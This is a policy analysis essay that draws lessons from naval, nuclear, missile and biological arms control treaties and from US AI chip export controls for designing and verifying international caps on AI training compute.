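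The treaty limited cruisers, the next size down, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns each, but did not limit their number. The navies promptly competed to build cruisers right up to those limits. The United States, Britain and Japan did not agree to cap their cruiser fleets until 1930, in a second treaty signed in London. The 1922 treaty also let countries finish some half-built battleships and battlecruisers as aircraft carriers. Two of these, Japan's Akagi and Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The limit on battleships, the strongest weapon of the day, had helped the development of the carriers that replaced them. An AI agreement could likewise encourage newer methods if it capped today's kind of training run and left those methods unrestricted.

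Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that spies and newspapers were enough to check the treaty's limits on battleships without shipyard inspections, because a battleship was enormous, took years to build and usually stood in the open. Spies couldn't detect a small excess in weight, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed, but the British navy was confident that it would notice a large excess. Japan wanted a fleet as large as the American one, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The limits on battleships expired at the end of 1936, and Britain began building two new battleships the next day.

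Caps on chips or on large training runs are the nearest equivalents in AI to limits on battleships. Like a battleship, a big data centre is hard to hide and slow to build. But the comparison is imperfect, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could exceed MIRI's proposed cap on training in about three days, and nobody could secretly build a battleship that quickly.

Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union also limited what they could count. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a five-year freeze on the number of silos and submarine tubes for launching long-range missiles. Satellites could photograph silos, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. However, the freeze didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

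The United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three warheads and could aim them at separate targets. It eventually had 550 of these missiles, one per launcher, carrying 1,650 warheads in total. The Soviet Union followed with missiles that could carry up to ten. The limit on launchers held, but both countries could hit many more targets with the same number of launchers.

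A freeze on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness, because developers could still get more out of each chip by improving their algorithms, just as the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. If anything, the problem would be worse for AI. A missile can carry only so many warheads, and each side could watch the other's test flights, but AI training methods may become at least three times as efficient every year, largely out of sight. The superpowers did eventually limit warheads directly and inspect each other's missiles to count them, but the first treaty to require this took effect only in the 1990s.

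### A threshold measured in kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear tests stronger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the strength of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty is the closest precedent for a capability ceiling because it limited measured performance.

Measuring the strength of nuclear tests caused years of dispute. Each side estimated the other's from seismic waves, which depend on the rock as well as the explosion. American scientists knew the rock in Nevada best, but the rock under the main Soviet test site carried the waves more efficiently, so a Soviet test looked stronger than an equal American one. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, while many seismologists thought its tests complied.

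The negotiators agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year wouldn't count as violations. They also agreed that, once the treaty was ratified, they would exchange data about their test sites to make the estimates more accurate. But the US Senate didn't approve the treaty until 1990, although both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime. Better measurement ended the dispute. In 1988 each side's scientists measured an explosion at the other's test site, and a new protocol then gave both sides the right to do this for any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last test.

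The dispute resembles one that two countries might have over GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on the same puzzles depending on the software around it. But better instruments will measure a nuclear explosion's yield more accurately, whereas a model has no single true score, so the countries would also have to agree on what to measure. The nuclear dispute had lower stakes too, because a 170-kiloton test would have given neither superpower a decisive advantage, while slightly exceeding an AI ceiling might give one country such an advantage.

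A complete ban on nuclear tests is easier to check than a limit on their size, because sensors only have to show whether an explosion took place. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure by the international network of about 300 sensor stations used to detect tests. For the same reason, a ban on all AI training would be easier to check than a ceiling, but few people want such a ban.

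### A class of missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Because the ban was total, finding a single such missile was enough to prove a violation.

The two sides took longer to agree on inspections than on the ban. As Coe and Vaynman describe, the United States first demanded the right to inspect any missile site at any time. It then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in America, and decided it couldn't accept its own proposal. Under the final treaty, each side kept permanent watch on just one of the other's factories. At the Soviet factory, the Americans used a sensor that showed whether a missile coming out was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

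These inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 it withdrew. By then China, which had never joined, had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range, and American officials gave this as another reason to leave.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that is sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to confront opponents who break agreements and keeps observing the terms long after those opponents have stopped. The INF Treaty partly supports this, since Washington withdrew five years after it publicly accused Russia of a violation. The Threshold Test Ban is a counterexample, because Washington made an accusation that was probably wrong. A five-year delay was tolerable for one type of missile, but in Gan's model of an AI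 pause, a cheating follower can overtake the leader in one year.

The AI counterpart to the INF Treaty would be a ban on superintelligence or some other class of system. Test flights reveal a missile's range, and inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, but nobody has an equally convincing way to show that every copy of a model has been deleted.

### Plutonium and uranium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main precedent for controlling inputs, though it doesn't cap them. A country that has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons may still run reactors and enrich uranium. It must declare its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that none of it goes into weapons. The AI equivalent would be a register of chips, with checks on how they are used.

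The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect within a month if that much separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium goes missing. It allows three months for the same material in spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because a country would need longer to turn these into a weapon. The agency therefore bases its inspection schedule on breakout time, and an AI agreement would need to do the same.

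A significant quantity of compute would be much harder to define than one of plutonium. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and 8 kilograms is still a usable threshold 80 years later. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 4 × 10^22 in five years, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold.

Nuclear inspections have worked well at declared sites and poorly elsewhere. According to Baker, the original system repeatedly missed secret facilities, although others discovered the weapons programmes, or the countries abandoned them, before the countries had built a bomb. Iraq came close to building one before the 1991 Gulf War despite regular inspections. This frightened governments into giving the IAEA wider rights to investigate undeclared sites, with tips from national intelligence agencies.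 Baker knows of no major failure in countries that have accepted the stronger system.

Inspectors also can't make a country stay. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It permits work on dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes, so whether a laboratory complies can depend on what its owners intend. The convention does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of breaking it may complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

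The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three sponsors, enlarged its weapons programme after signing. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted to the programme in 1992.

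A ban on dangerous AI capabilities with an exception for safety research would have a similar gap. A country could build the forbidden system and call it safety research, and outsiders might find out only from an accident or a defector. The case shows that one major power was willing to sign a ban on capabilities and ignore it for about 20 years. It doesn't show that such bans must fail, because nobody tried to verify this one.

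### Why inspections put states off

Coe and Vaynman explain that arms control agreements of any kind are rare because inspections often can't reveal enough to show that a state is complying without also revealing so much that its rival gains a military advantage.

Their model is a bargain between a state that might secretly arm and a rival that monitors it. Leaving out a discount factor close to 1, cheating doesn't pay as long as

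[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which the cheat stands to lose, G is the gain from the new weapon, and k is the cost of trying. λ appears on the left because success also ends the agreement.

Suppose S is 4, G is 20 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, monitors need to detect at least 17 per cent of failed efforts. If the chance rises to 20 per cent, they need to detect at least 69 per cent. An agreement is possible only if monitors can detect that many without learning too much else. Gan's model of a long AI pause has the same problem, because a secret project gets faster as chips accumulate.

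The model also implies that an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. Inspections could then be made thorough enough to detect cheating, and the state would have no reason to refuse them. Sensors that reveal little about a company's AI models could therefore matter more to an AI treaty than the choice of threshold. But Coe and Vaynman assume that the rival can respond to a breach as quickly under the agreement as without it. That may not hold after an AI pause, because the rival might first have to restart an idle programme.

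The theory fits the period between the world wars well. Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft, so spying alone couldn't verify compliance. Britain refused inspections because they would have shown how few supplies it had and made its promise to defend France look worthless. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors for a similar reason. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the inspectors wanted to see palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and question staff in the office that protected him, while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. If an AI company kept inspectors away from its code, its rivals would have the same difficulty telling whether it was protecting a trade secret or hiding a violation.

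The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to reconcile with the model, which predicts no agreement where monitoring is too weak to deter cheating. Perhaps the best explanation is that signing required little of either superpower, since the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969 and the Soviet Union didn't intend to comply.

### Civilian uses and shared secrets

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, try to predict which technologies will have this problem by asking how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If the uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is widely used, inspectors will also learn more about things the agreement doesn't cover. Agreements are least likely where both are true, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

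They applied this to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, making 29 cases. The table gives six of them.

| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian uses? | Widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warships between the wars | Yes | Yes | Limits that intelligence services could check |
| Long-range rockets in the 1960s | No | No | Talks on a freeze failed |
| Long-range missiles in the 1970s | Yes | No | SALT I, checked by satellite |
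| Nuclear material | No | No | Non-Proliferation Treaty, with intrusive inspections |
| Space technology since 1970 | No | Yes | Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed |
| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Yes | A ban without verification |

Nuclear inspections were acceptable because a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Limits on anti-satellite weapons were much harder to verify, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. During the talks of 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused but couldn't think of a way to prove that it wasn't one. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much about other military and civilian uses of space.

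Five of the 29 cases fall in the dead zone, and the only agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention. This supports the theory, although five is a small number. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall there too, because a military model may look like a civilian one until somebody examines its inner workings, and governments won't want rivals to do that.

Their data can't directly test a limit on compute, because they cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, not components such as microprocessors or the means of production. They think most of the excluded technologies would also have been hard to distinguish and widely used, and that no international agreement has limited them. But they think countries had little to gain from limiting such components, which may no longer be true of AI chips.

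### Conditions for success

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) review attempts to limit weapons from ancient times onwards and conclude that an agreement must be both desirable and feasible. In judging whether a limit is desirable, a state weighs how useful the weapon is to it against how horrible or destabilising the weapon would be in an enemy's hands, and usefulness matters most. To be feasible, an agreement needs a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't, and the parties must be able to comply in practice and check on each other. It also helps if few parties have to consent.

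Their paper is about military uses of AI, so applying these conditions to frontier development goes beyond what it covers. Usefulness counts heavily against any agreement, because governments expect frontier AI to help with nearly everything. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a later article by the same two researchers, likens AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine. It gives the contrast between nuclear and chemical weapons as the best illustration of how desirability works. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive, yet most countries have given up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals, presumably because nothing else deters an enemy as well. Governments would probably give up frontier AI only if they thought it endangered them, and Grace and Aguirre argue much the same.

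A compute cap is clearer than a capability ceiling. Scharre and Lamberth think simple rules, such as "no gas", are the most likely to last. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is a definite number, though an arbitrary one. But the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was also definite, and seismologists and diplomats argued about it for 16 years. A clear number helps only if the parties can also measure it.

A compute cap is also easier to comply with than a capability cap, because a developer can decide in advance how much compute to use but not how capable the model will turn out to be. Limits that are hard to comply with can collapse quickly, as the submarine rules agreed between the world wars did. Crews found them almost impossible to follow in battle, since a submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant ship made itself an easy target.

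Both kinds of AI limit benefit for now from needing few parties, because the United States and China have most of the leading developers. SALT I and the INF Treaty each needed only two signatures, but the INF Treaty became less attractive once a third country had the same kind of missiles. If better methods let more countries build frontier models, either kind of AI agreement will need more members.

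Scharre and Lamberth judge an agreement by whether states held back in practice, and they count the bans on biological and chemical weapons among the most successful despite the violations. Vaynman and Volpe, however, call the Biological Weapons Convention flawed as a cooperative institution. They are probably judging different things, since hardly any country has used biological weapons since 1972, but the convention failed to stop a superpower from making them. An agreement on advanced AI may need to do what the convention failed to do and prevent systems from being built at all, because some of the people who propose limits fear that a single system could escape control.

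### How much the cases can prove

The naval treaties and SALT I limited large objects that could be counted, which made them easier to check than a threshold on performance or a ban that depended on intentions, but they didn't last longer. The battleship limits expired after 14 years and SALT I was a five-year freeze, while the Threshold Test Ban and the Biological Weapons Convention are still in force. There are only a handful of cases, and the treaties differed in more than the kind of limit, so they don't establish that states should limit large objects they can count.

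The missile freeze that failed in 1964 and the one that succeeded in 1972 show how hard it is to tell why a limit holds. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success. Vaynman and Volpe point out that military missiles had moved into underground silos while space rockets still stood on open launch pads, so analysts could finally tell them apart. In the same years, the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, which made a freeze more acceptable to both. All three explanations are plausible, and there is no comparable case in which only one of these things changed.

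Powerful states also choose what treaties limit, and they tend to leave out the weapons they most want to keep. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating, which are to reduce weapons, to make war less likely, and to gain an advantage over the other side. It finds all three in the American approach to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A limit may therefore last because it was easy to verify, or because the strongest party didn't mind obeying it. The United States might not mind obeying compute limits as long as it starts with more chips than China, but a cap that removed this advantage might appeal to it much less.

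Politics can make an agreement possible or destroy it even when the technology stays the same. Jane Vaynman's book argues, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can open the way to arms control. The INF talks fit this, since they failed before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and succeeded afterwards. Politics damaged New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, even though it had some of the best verification of any treaty. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process a year after invading Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026.

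In several cases that have little else in common, states that limited one thing put their effort into whatever the treaty left out, such as cruisers, extra warheads or undeclared nuclear sites. This happened whether or not the limits were easy to verify. An AI agreement of either kind should probably include a quick way to add new limits, because the naval powers took eight years to cap their cruisers.

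Baker also notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA began with research reactors and only later covered all the nuclear facilities in a country, and the superpowers accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. This supports starting with a modest register of chips. But early failures improved the nuclear system as much as early successes did, and Iraq's hidden programme prompted its biggest reform. If the first serious failure of an AI agreement allowed someone to build a superintelligence, people might not get the chance to learn from it.

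### Is AI too different?

In their chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe go further than they did in 2023 and reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI" as fundamentally flawed. Checking a general-purpose AI model would probably require access to its algorithms, its training data and information about how its owner uses it. A rival could learn far more from these than from inspecting a power station. The collection's editors report broad agreement among the contributors that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI.

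Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead of limits on AI itself. The leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI systems visibly different from civilian ones, for example through digital watermarks or special hardware, and would make these standards a condition of selling military AI to anyone else. Péczeli (2024) similarly thinks that arms control should manage competition in emerging technologies rather than limit their development. These approaches might make war less likely, but they would not slow a company close to automating its own research.

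Some people still want to apply arms control to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) urges AI researchers to take part in it, though for military systems rather than frontier development as a whole.

The sceptics' argument is mostly about models, and the best reply is that a compute limit applies to chips. If a treaty banned military AI and allowed civilian AI, inspectors would have to tell the two apart. A cap on all large training runs would cover both, so inspectors wouldn't need to know a run's purpose. They would still need to distinguish training from ordinary use, but that is a narrower question, and they may be able to answer it with a sensor, without anyone reading the code.

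Baker examined this possibility before the sceptics' 2025 chapter appeared. He considered rules on training that inspectors would enforce through mechanisms built into advanced chips, and compared each likely obstacle with its nuclear equivalent. Companies would have to disclose the locations of their data centres, much as the superpowers once told each other where their nuclear missile bases were. He roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost governments about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. He concludes that the difficulties could be reduced to a level that states have managed before.

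That conclusion depends on work that was unfinished when Baker wrote. Somebody has to develop secure ways to check chips without exposing what is on them, and governments have to set up at least a basic inspection system in advance. Baker also looked only at verification. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must be willing to strike a deal before its enforcement is worth discussing.

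The sceptics therefore seem right about capability thresholds, which can't be enforced without testing the models, but less convincing about compute. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, a data centre lies between a nuclear plant and a satellite. A large one is easy to find, but inspectors need to go inside to learn what it is used for, as American officials found with nuclear plants in the 1960s. Unlike a nuclear plant, it may also contain the secrets of thousands of customers.

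Governments might be able to change that. American and Soviet missiles became easy to distinguish from space rockets because both countries put the missiles in silos to protect them from attack. If AI companies had to train their largest models in separate buildings that served no customers, inspectors there would see much less information they didn't need. They would still see the developer's own methods, and the arrangement would work only as long as training a frontier model required a large building.

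## What do export controls show about limiting inputs?

Since 2022 the United States has limited China's supply of AI chips without limiting its own. A compute cap would bind both countries, so only some lessons from export controls apply to it.

Under a cap on compute, smugglers would still move chips, developers would still look for substitutes, and a threshold in operations per second would still go out of date. But China never consented to the American export controls and gains by getting round them, whereas a government that had signed a cap would have some reason to enforce it at home. A cap would therefore probably be evaded less than export controls are, at least while its members still wanted it.

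### Computers in the Cold War

From 1949 the United States and its allies kept a common list of goods they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. They agreed on the list in an informal body, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), and each member enforced it under its own laws. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines suitable for making submarine propellers, with computer controls from a Norwegian firm. The sale became a public scandal only in 1987. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno argued in a 1992 history of CoCom that the allies cooperated best on a short list of goods with clear military value, and much less well when Washington wanted to damage the Soviet economy as a whole.

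The Soviet Union also copied what it couldn't buy. From the late 1960s, its engineers built computers modelled on IBM's System/360. The machines were usable, but copying kept the country behind IBM.

Deciding which computers to control became harder every year. After CoCom closed in 1994, the United States kept its own threshold for export controls, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1996 American companies needed a licence to sell a military buyer in Russia or China any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. By 2002 the government had raised the threshold to 190,000, equivalent to doubling it every 11 months. It had little choice, because ordinary computers kept exceeding the limit. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer on the grounds that American law restricted its export.

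Buyers could also buy more machines that were each below the threshold. The General Accounting Office, which audited the government for Congress, concluded in December 2000 that controls on individual computers were ineffective because a country could link many small ones together.

Seymour Goodman and colleagues concluded in a 1995 study of these controls that a threshold makes sense only if it is higher than the performance of machines too cheap and common to track, but lower than the performance a dangerous use requires. Once ordinary machines reach the dangerous level, no threshold can meet both conditions.

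For AI, this range shrinks from both ends as hardware gets cheaper and better training methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. MIRI's draft treaty would register clusters of more than 16 H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If computing power per dollar keeps improving 1.3-fold a year, the same power will cost about $36,000 in 2035, and inspectors will have far more owners to track.

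### An export rule based on capability

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 countries announced in 1987, uses a capability threshold. Its members promise to refuse nearly all exports of rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms, and an attacker in a compact region would need a range of about 300 kilometres.

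Even these quantities caused disputes, because a missile flies further with a lighter warhead. China maintained that its M-11 missile's range was too short for the rules to cover it. The United States replied that the missile would fly more than 300 kilometres if it carried only 500 kilograms. The regime's rules take this trade-off into account, so a maker can't avoid the controls by advertising a heavier warhead and a shorter range. An AI treaty would need a similar rule about which tools a model may use during a test.

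The threshold also covered machines its designers hadn't considered. Large surveillance drones could exceed it, and in 2020 the United States decided to treat those slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they were below it.

The regime has no inspectors and can't bind countries that haven't joined. It helped end Argentina's Condor II missile programme, which relied on European companies, but North Korea, which never joined, sold missiles to Iran and Pakistan. In a 2003 study of the regime, Dinshaw Mistry found that it slowed several missile programmes but couldn't stop countries that had outside suppliers or strong industries of their own. China increasingly has such an industry for AI chips. American export controls can't cover Chinese-made chips, but a compute cap would if China joined.

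### Chips that fit just under the limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required companies to get a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to sell China a chip that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. The second limit covered chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second, according to Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

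The controls covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid them by changing one feature. Within about a month, it announced the A800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

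The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year after the first rule. It required a licence for any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

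The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that officials dropped the limit on data exchange and added one on "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. They wanted to stop buyers from combining several smaller chips to match a restricted one, a workaround similar to the one the auditors had described in 2000. Export Compliance Daily also describes a lower tier of limits, which covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

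Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

| Rule | Limit | Product just below it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile regime, 1987 | 500 kg carried 300 km | Russia's Iskander-E missile: 480 kg, 280 km |
| US chip rule, 2022 | 600 gigabytes a second between chips | Nvidia A800: 400 |
| US chip rule, 2023, data-centre chips | TPP of 2,400, at moderate density | Nvidia H20: 2,368 |
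| US chip rule, 2023, gaming chips | TPP of 4,800 | Nvidia RTX 4090D: about 4,700 |

Products like these appear under limits on capability as well as limits on inputs. They do little harm if the limit is in the right place, since a missile with a range of 280 kilometres is less dangerous than one with a range of 1,000. The H20 was a bigger problem because the rule measured the wrong thing. Running a finished model depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 reads memory faster than an H100. Reinforcement learning also depends on memory speed, so a chip that looked slow by the official measure could still help improve models.

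A cap on total FLOP would be harder to design around than a list of chip features. But inspectors would still need a definition of which chips to count, and chip companies would have a reason to sell products that fell outside it.

### From a ban to licences and back

American policy then changed repeatedly. The US government stopped sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December, Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

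A January 2026 rule put this into effect. Officials would consider each application to export chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just below both limits, so officials seem to have set the thresholds to fit products they had already decided to allow. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), a company's exports to China could not exceed half of what it shipped to American customers. US laboratories had to test the chips, which also faced a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

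The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed in November 2026 that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that the US government had approved more than 879,000. The approvals came between December 2025 and May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If all 879,000 were H200s working together, they could perform about 9 × 10^26 operations in a month, close to the highest training cap in any of the proposals described earlier.

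Most of the H200 chips meant for Chinese companies never reached mainland China. In July a senior American official called exports of the H200 to China "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was holding back imports to favour Chinese chip-makers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, but each had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. By November several large Chinese companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips.

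This is encouraging for a compute cap. American officials have struggled for years to keep chips out of China, but the Chinese government stopped hundreds of thousands at its own border within months. Under a cap, both governments would be enforcing the limit. But Beijing was protecting a domestic industry, and it might be less strict about chips that its own developers badly needed and couldn't get at home.

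Domestic politics affected the American side too. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the official in charge of export controls had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Months later his agency issued much stricter rules and said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed them. A treaty would discourage such reversals but couldn't rule them out.

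### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without bringing it into China. Leading Chinese laboratories had gained access to Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips in other countries, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*.

The November 2026 rule is meant to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that companies need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the data centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to a calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed, and data centres that serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)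 notes that exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need licences too, with some exceptions.

With 750 H100s, a company could perform 10^24 FLOP in under six weeks, or 10^25 in about 13 months. The threshold would therefore be too high to enforce MIRI's cap but fairly safe for a cap of 10^27. A customer might also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. To catch this, someone would have to add up each customer's use across all of them, as a cap on a company's total compute would require anyway.

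### How many chips do smugglers move?

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody has counted the smuggled chips directly, so the researchers had to rely mostly on press reports and make assumptions about how much smuggling went unreported.

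An estimate based on documents is firmer but lower. In July 2025 the Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China in three months. That would be about 17,000 chips at $60,000 each, roughly the black-market price of a new B200. Criminal cases involve smaller amounts. In one of the largest of 2025, American prosecutors described the export or attempted export of at least $160 million of H100s and H200s.

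Court cases and contracts don't cover smugglers who leave no trail, while estimates based on traders' claims may count the same chips twice or include false boasts. The number of chips missing from public records gives a rough upper limit on smuggling, but most of those chips probably weren't smuggled. According to House Foreign Affairs Committee documents, some licence applications named possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries, so an official list of buyers is reliable only if someone checks who those companies are.

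For a cap, the size of each smuggled shipment matters as much as the total. A single developer with 140,000 smuggled chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks, but if those chips were spread over hundreds of owners, few of the owners could train a frontier model.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best models of any kind, based on when each group reached the same score on Epoch's capability index. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, but companies elsewhere make them too, and a Chinese company may keep its best model private. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. That figure is useful for judging cyber risk but may not apply to AI research or biology.

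Only AI Futures Project's estimate of four to eight months is directly about China's overall position. The group gives no method for it, so it is best treated as informed judgement. It is reassuring that the three figures agree, but they measure different things and may share the same errors. Researchers outside the companies mostly see released models. When American companies delay a release, as several did in 2026, the gap between released models shrinks even though the companies' private lead may be growing. Chinese developers can also train on the outputs of American models, which may raise their scores on familiar kinds of problem more than on new ones.

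The same gap in months also becomes a bigger difference in capability as progress speeds up, as under the nine-month lag rule. None of these figures measures how much of the gap is due to export controls, since American companies also have more money and had a head start.

### A lead that pays for restraint

Supporters of the controls argue that a leader can risk slowing down only if its rival isn't close behind. IFP want the United States to extend its lead to give it more time and leverage to manage the risks of automated AI research. They propose tightening the controls on chips and chipmaking machines, and helping companies stop rivals from copying their models' abilities.

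There is good evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The requests to ship 3.4 million chips also suggest that Chinese companies still wanted American hardware, although sellers may have asked for more than they expected to get.

The extra time may be modest, however. In the simplest version of Gan's model, a follower six months behind catches up about 16 months after the leader stops. With a quarter as many chips, the follower's own research would run at half the speed, and catching up would take between 21 and 22 months. The added delay is small because most of the follower's early progress comes from what it learns from the leader. AI Futures Project similarly says that China makes much of its progress by copying American models and using American methods.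 It thinks the United States might even end up further ahead by slowing down and improving security, because a fast leader with poor security soon has its models stolen.

A lead also doesn't guarantee restraint. American companies were ahead throughout the first four years of the controls, and for most of that time they used their lead to develop AI faster.

### A rival that learned to do without

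Critics think the controls failed to achieve their aim and did serious damage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that DeepSeek's models showed Chinese companies could build advanced AI despite the controls, sometimes without the safeguards that American companies use. It adds that worldwide safety rules are impossible without China, whose cooperation the controls have made much less likely. China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals. The essay also warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed American companies were about to reach human-level AI with Taiwanese chips.

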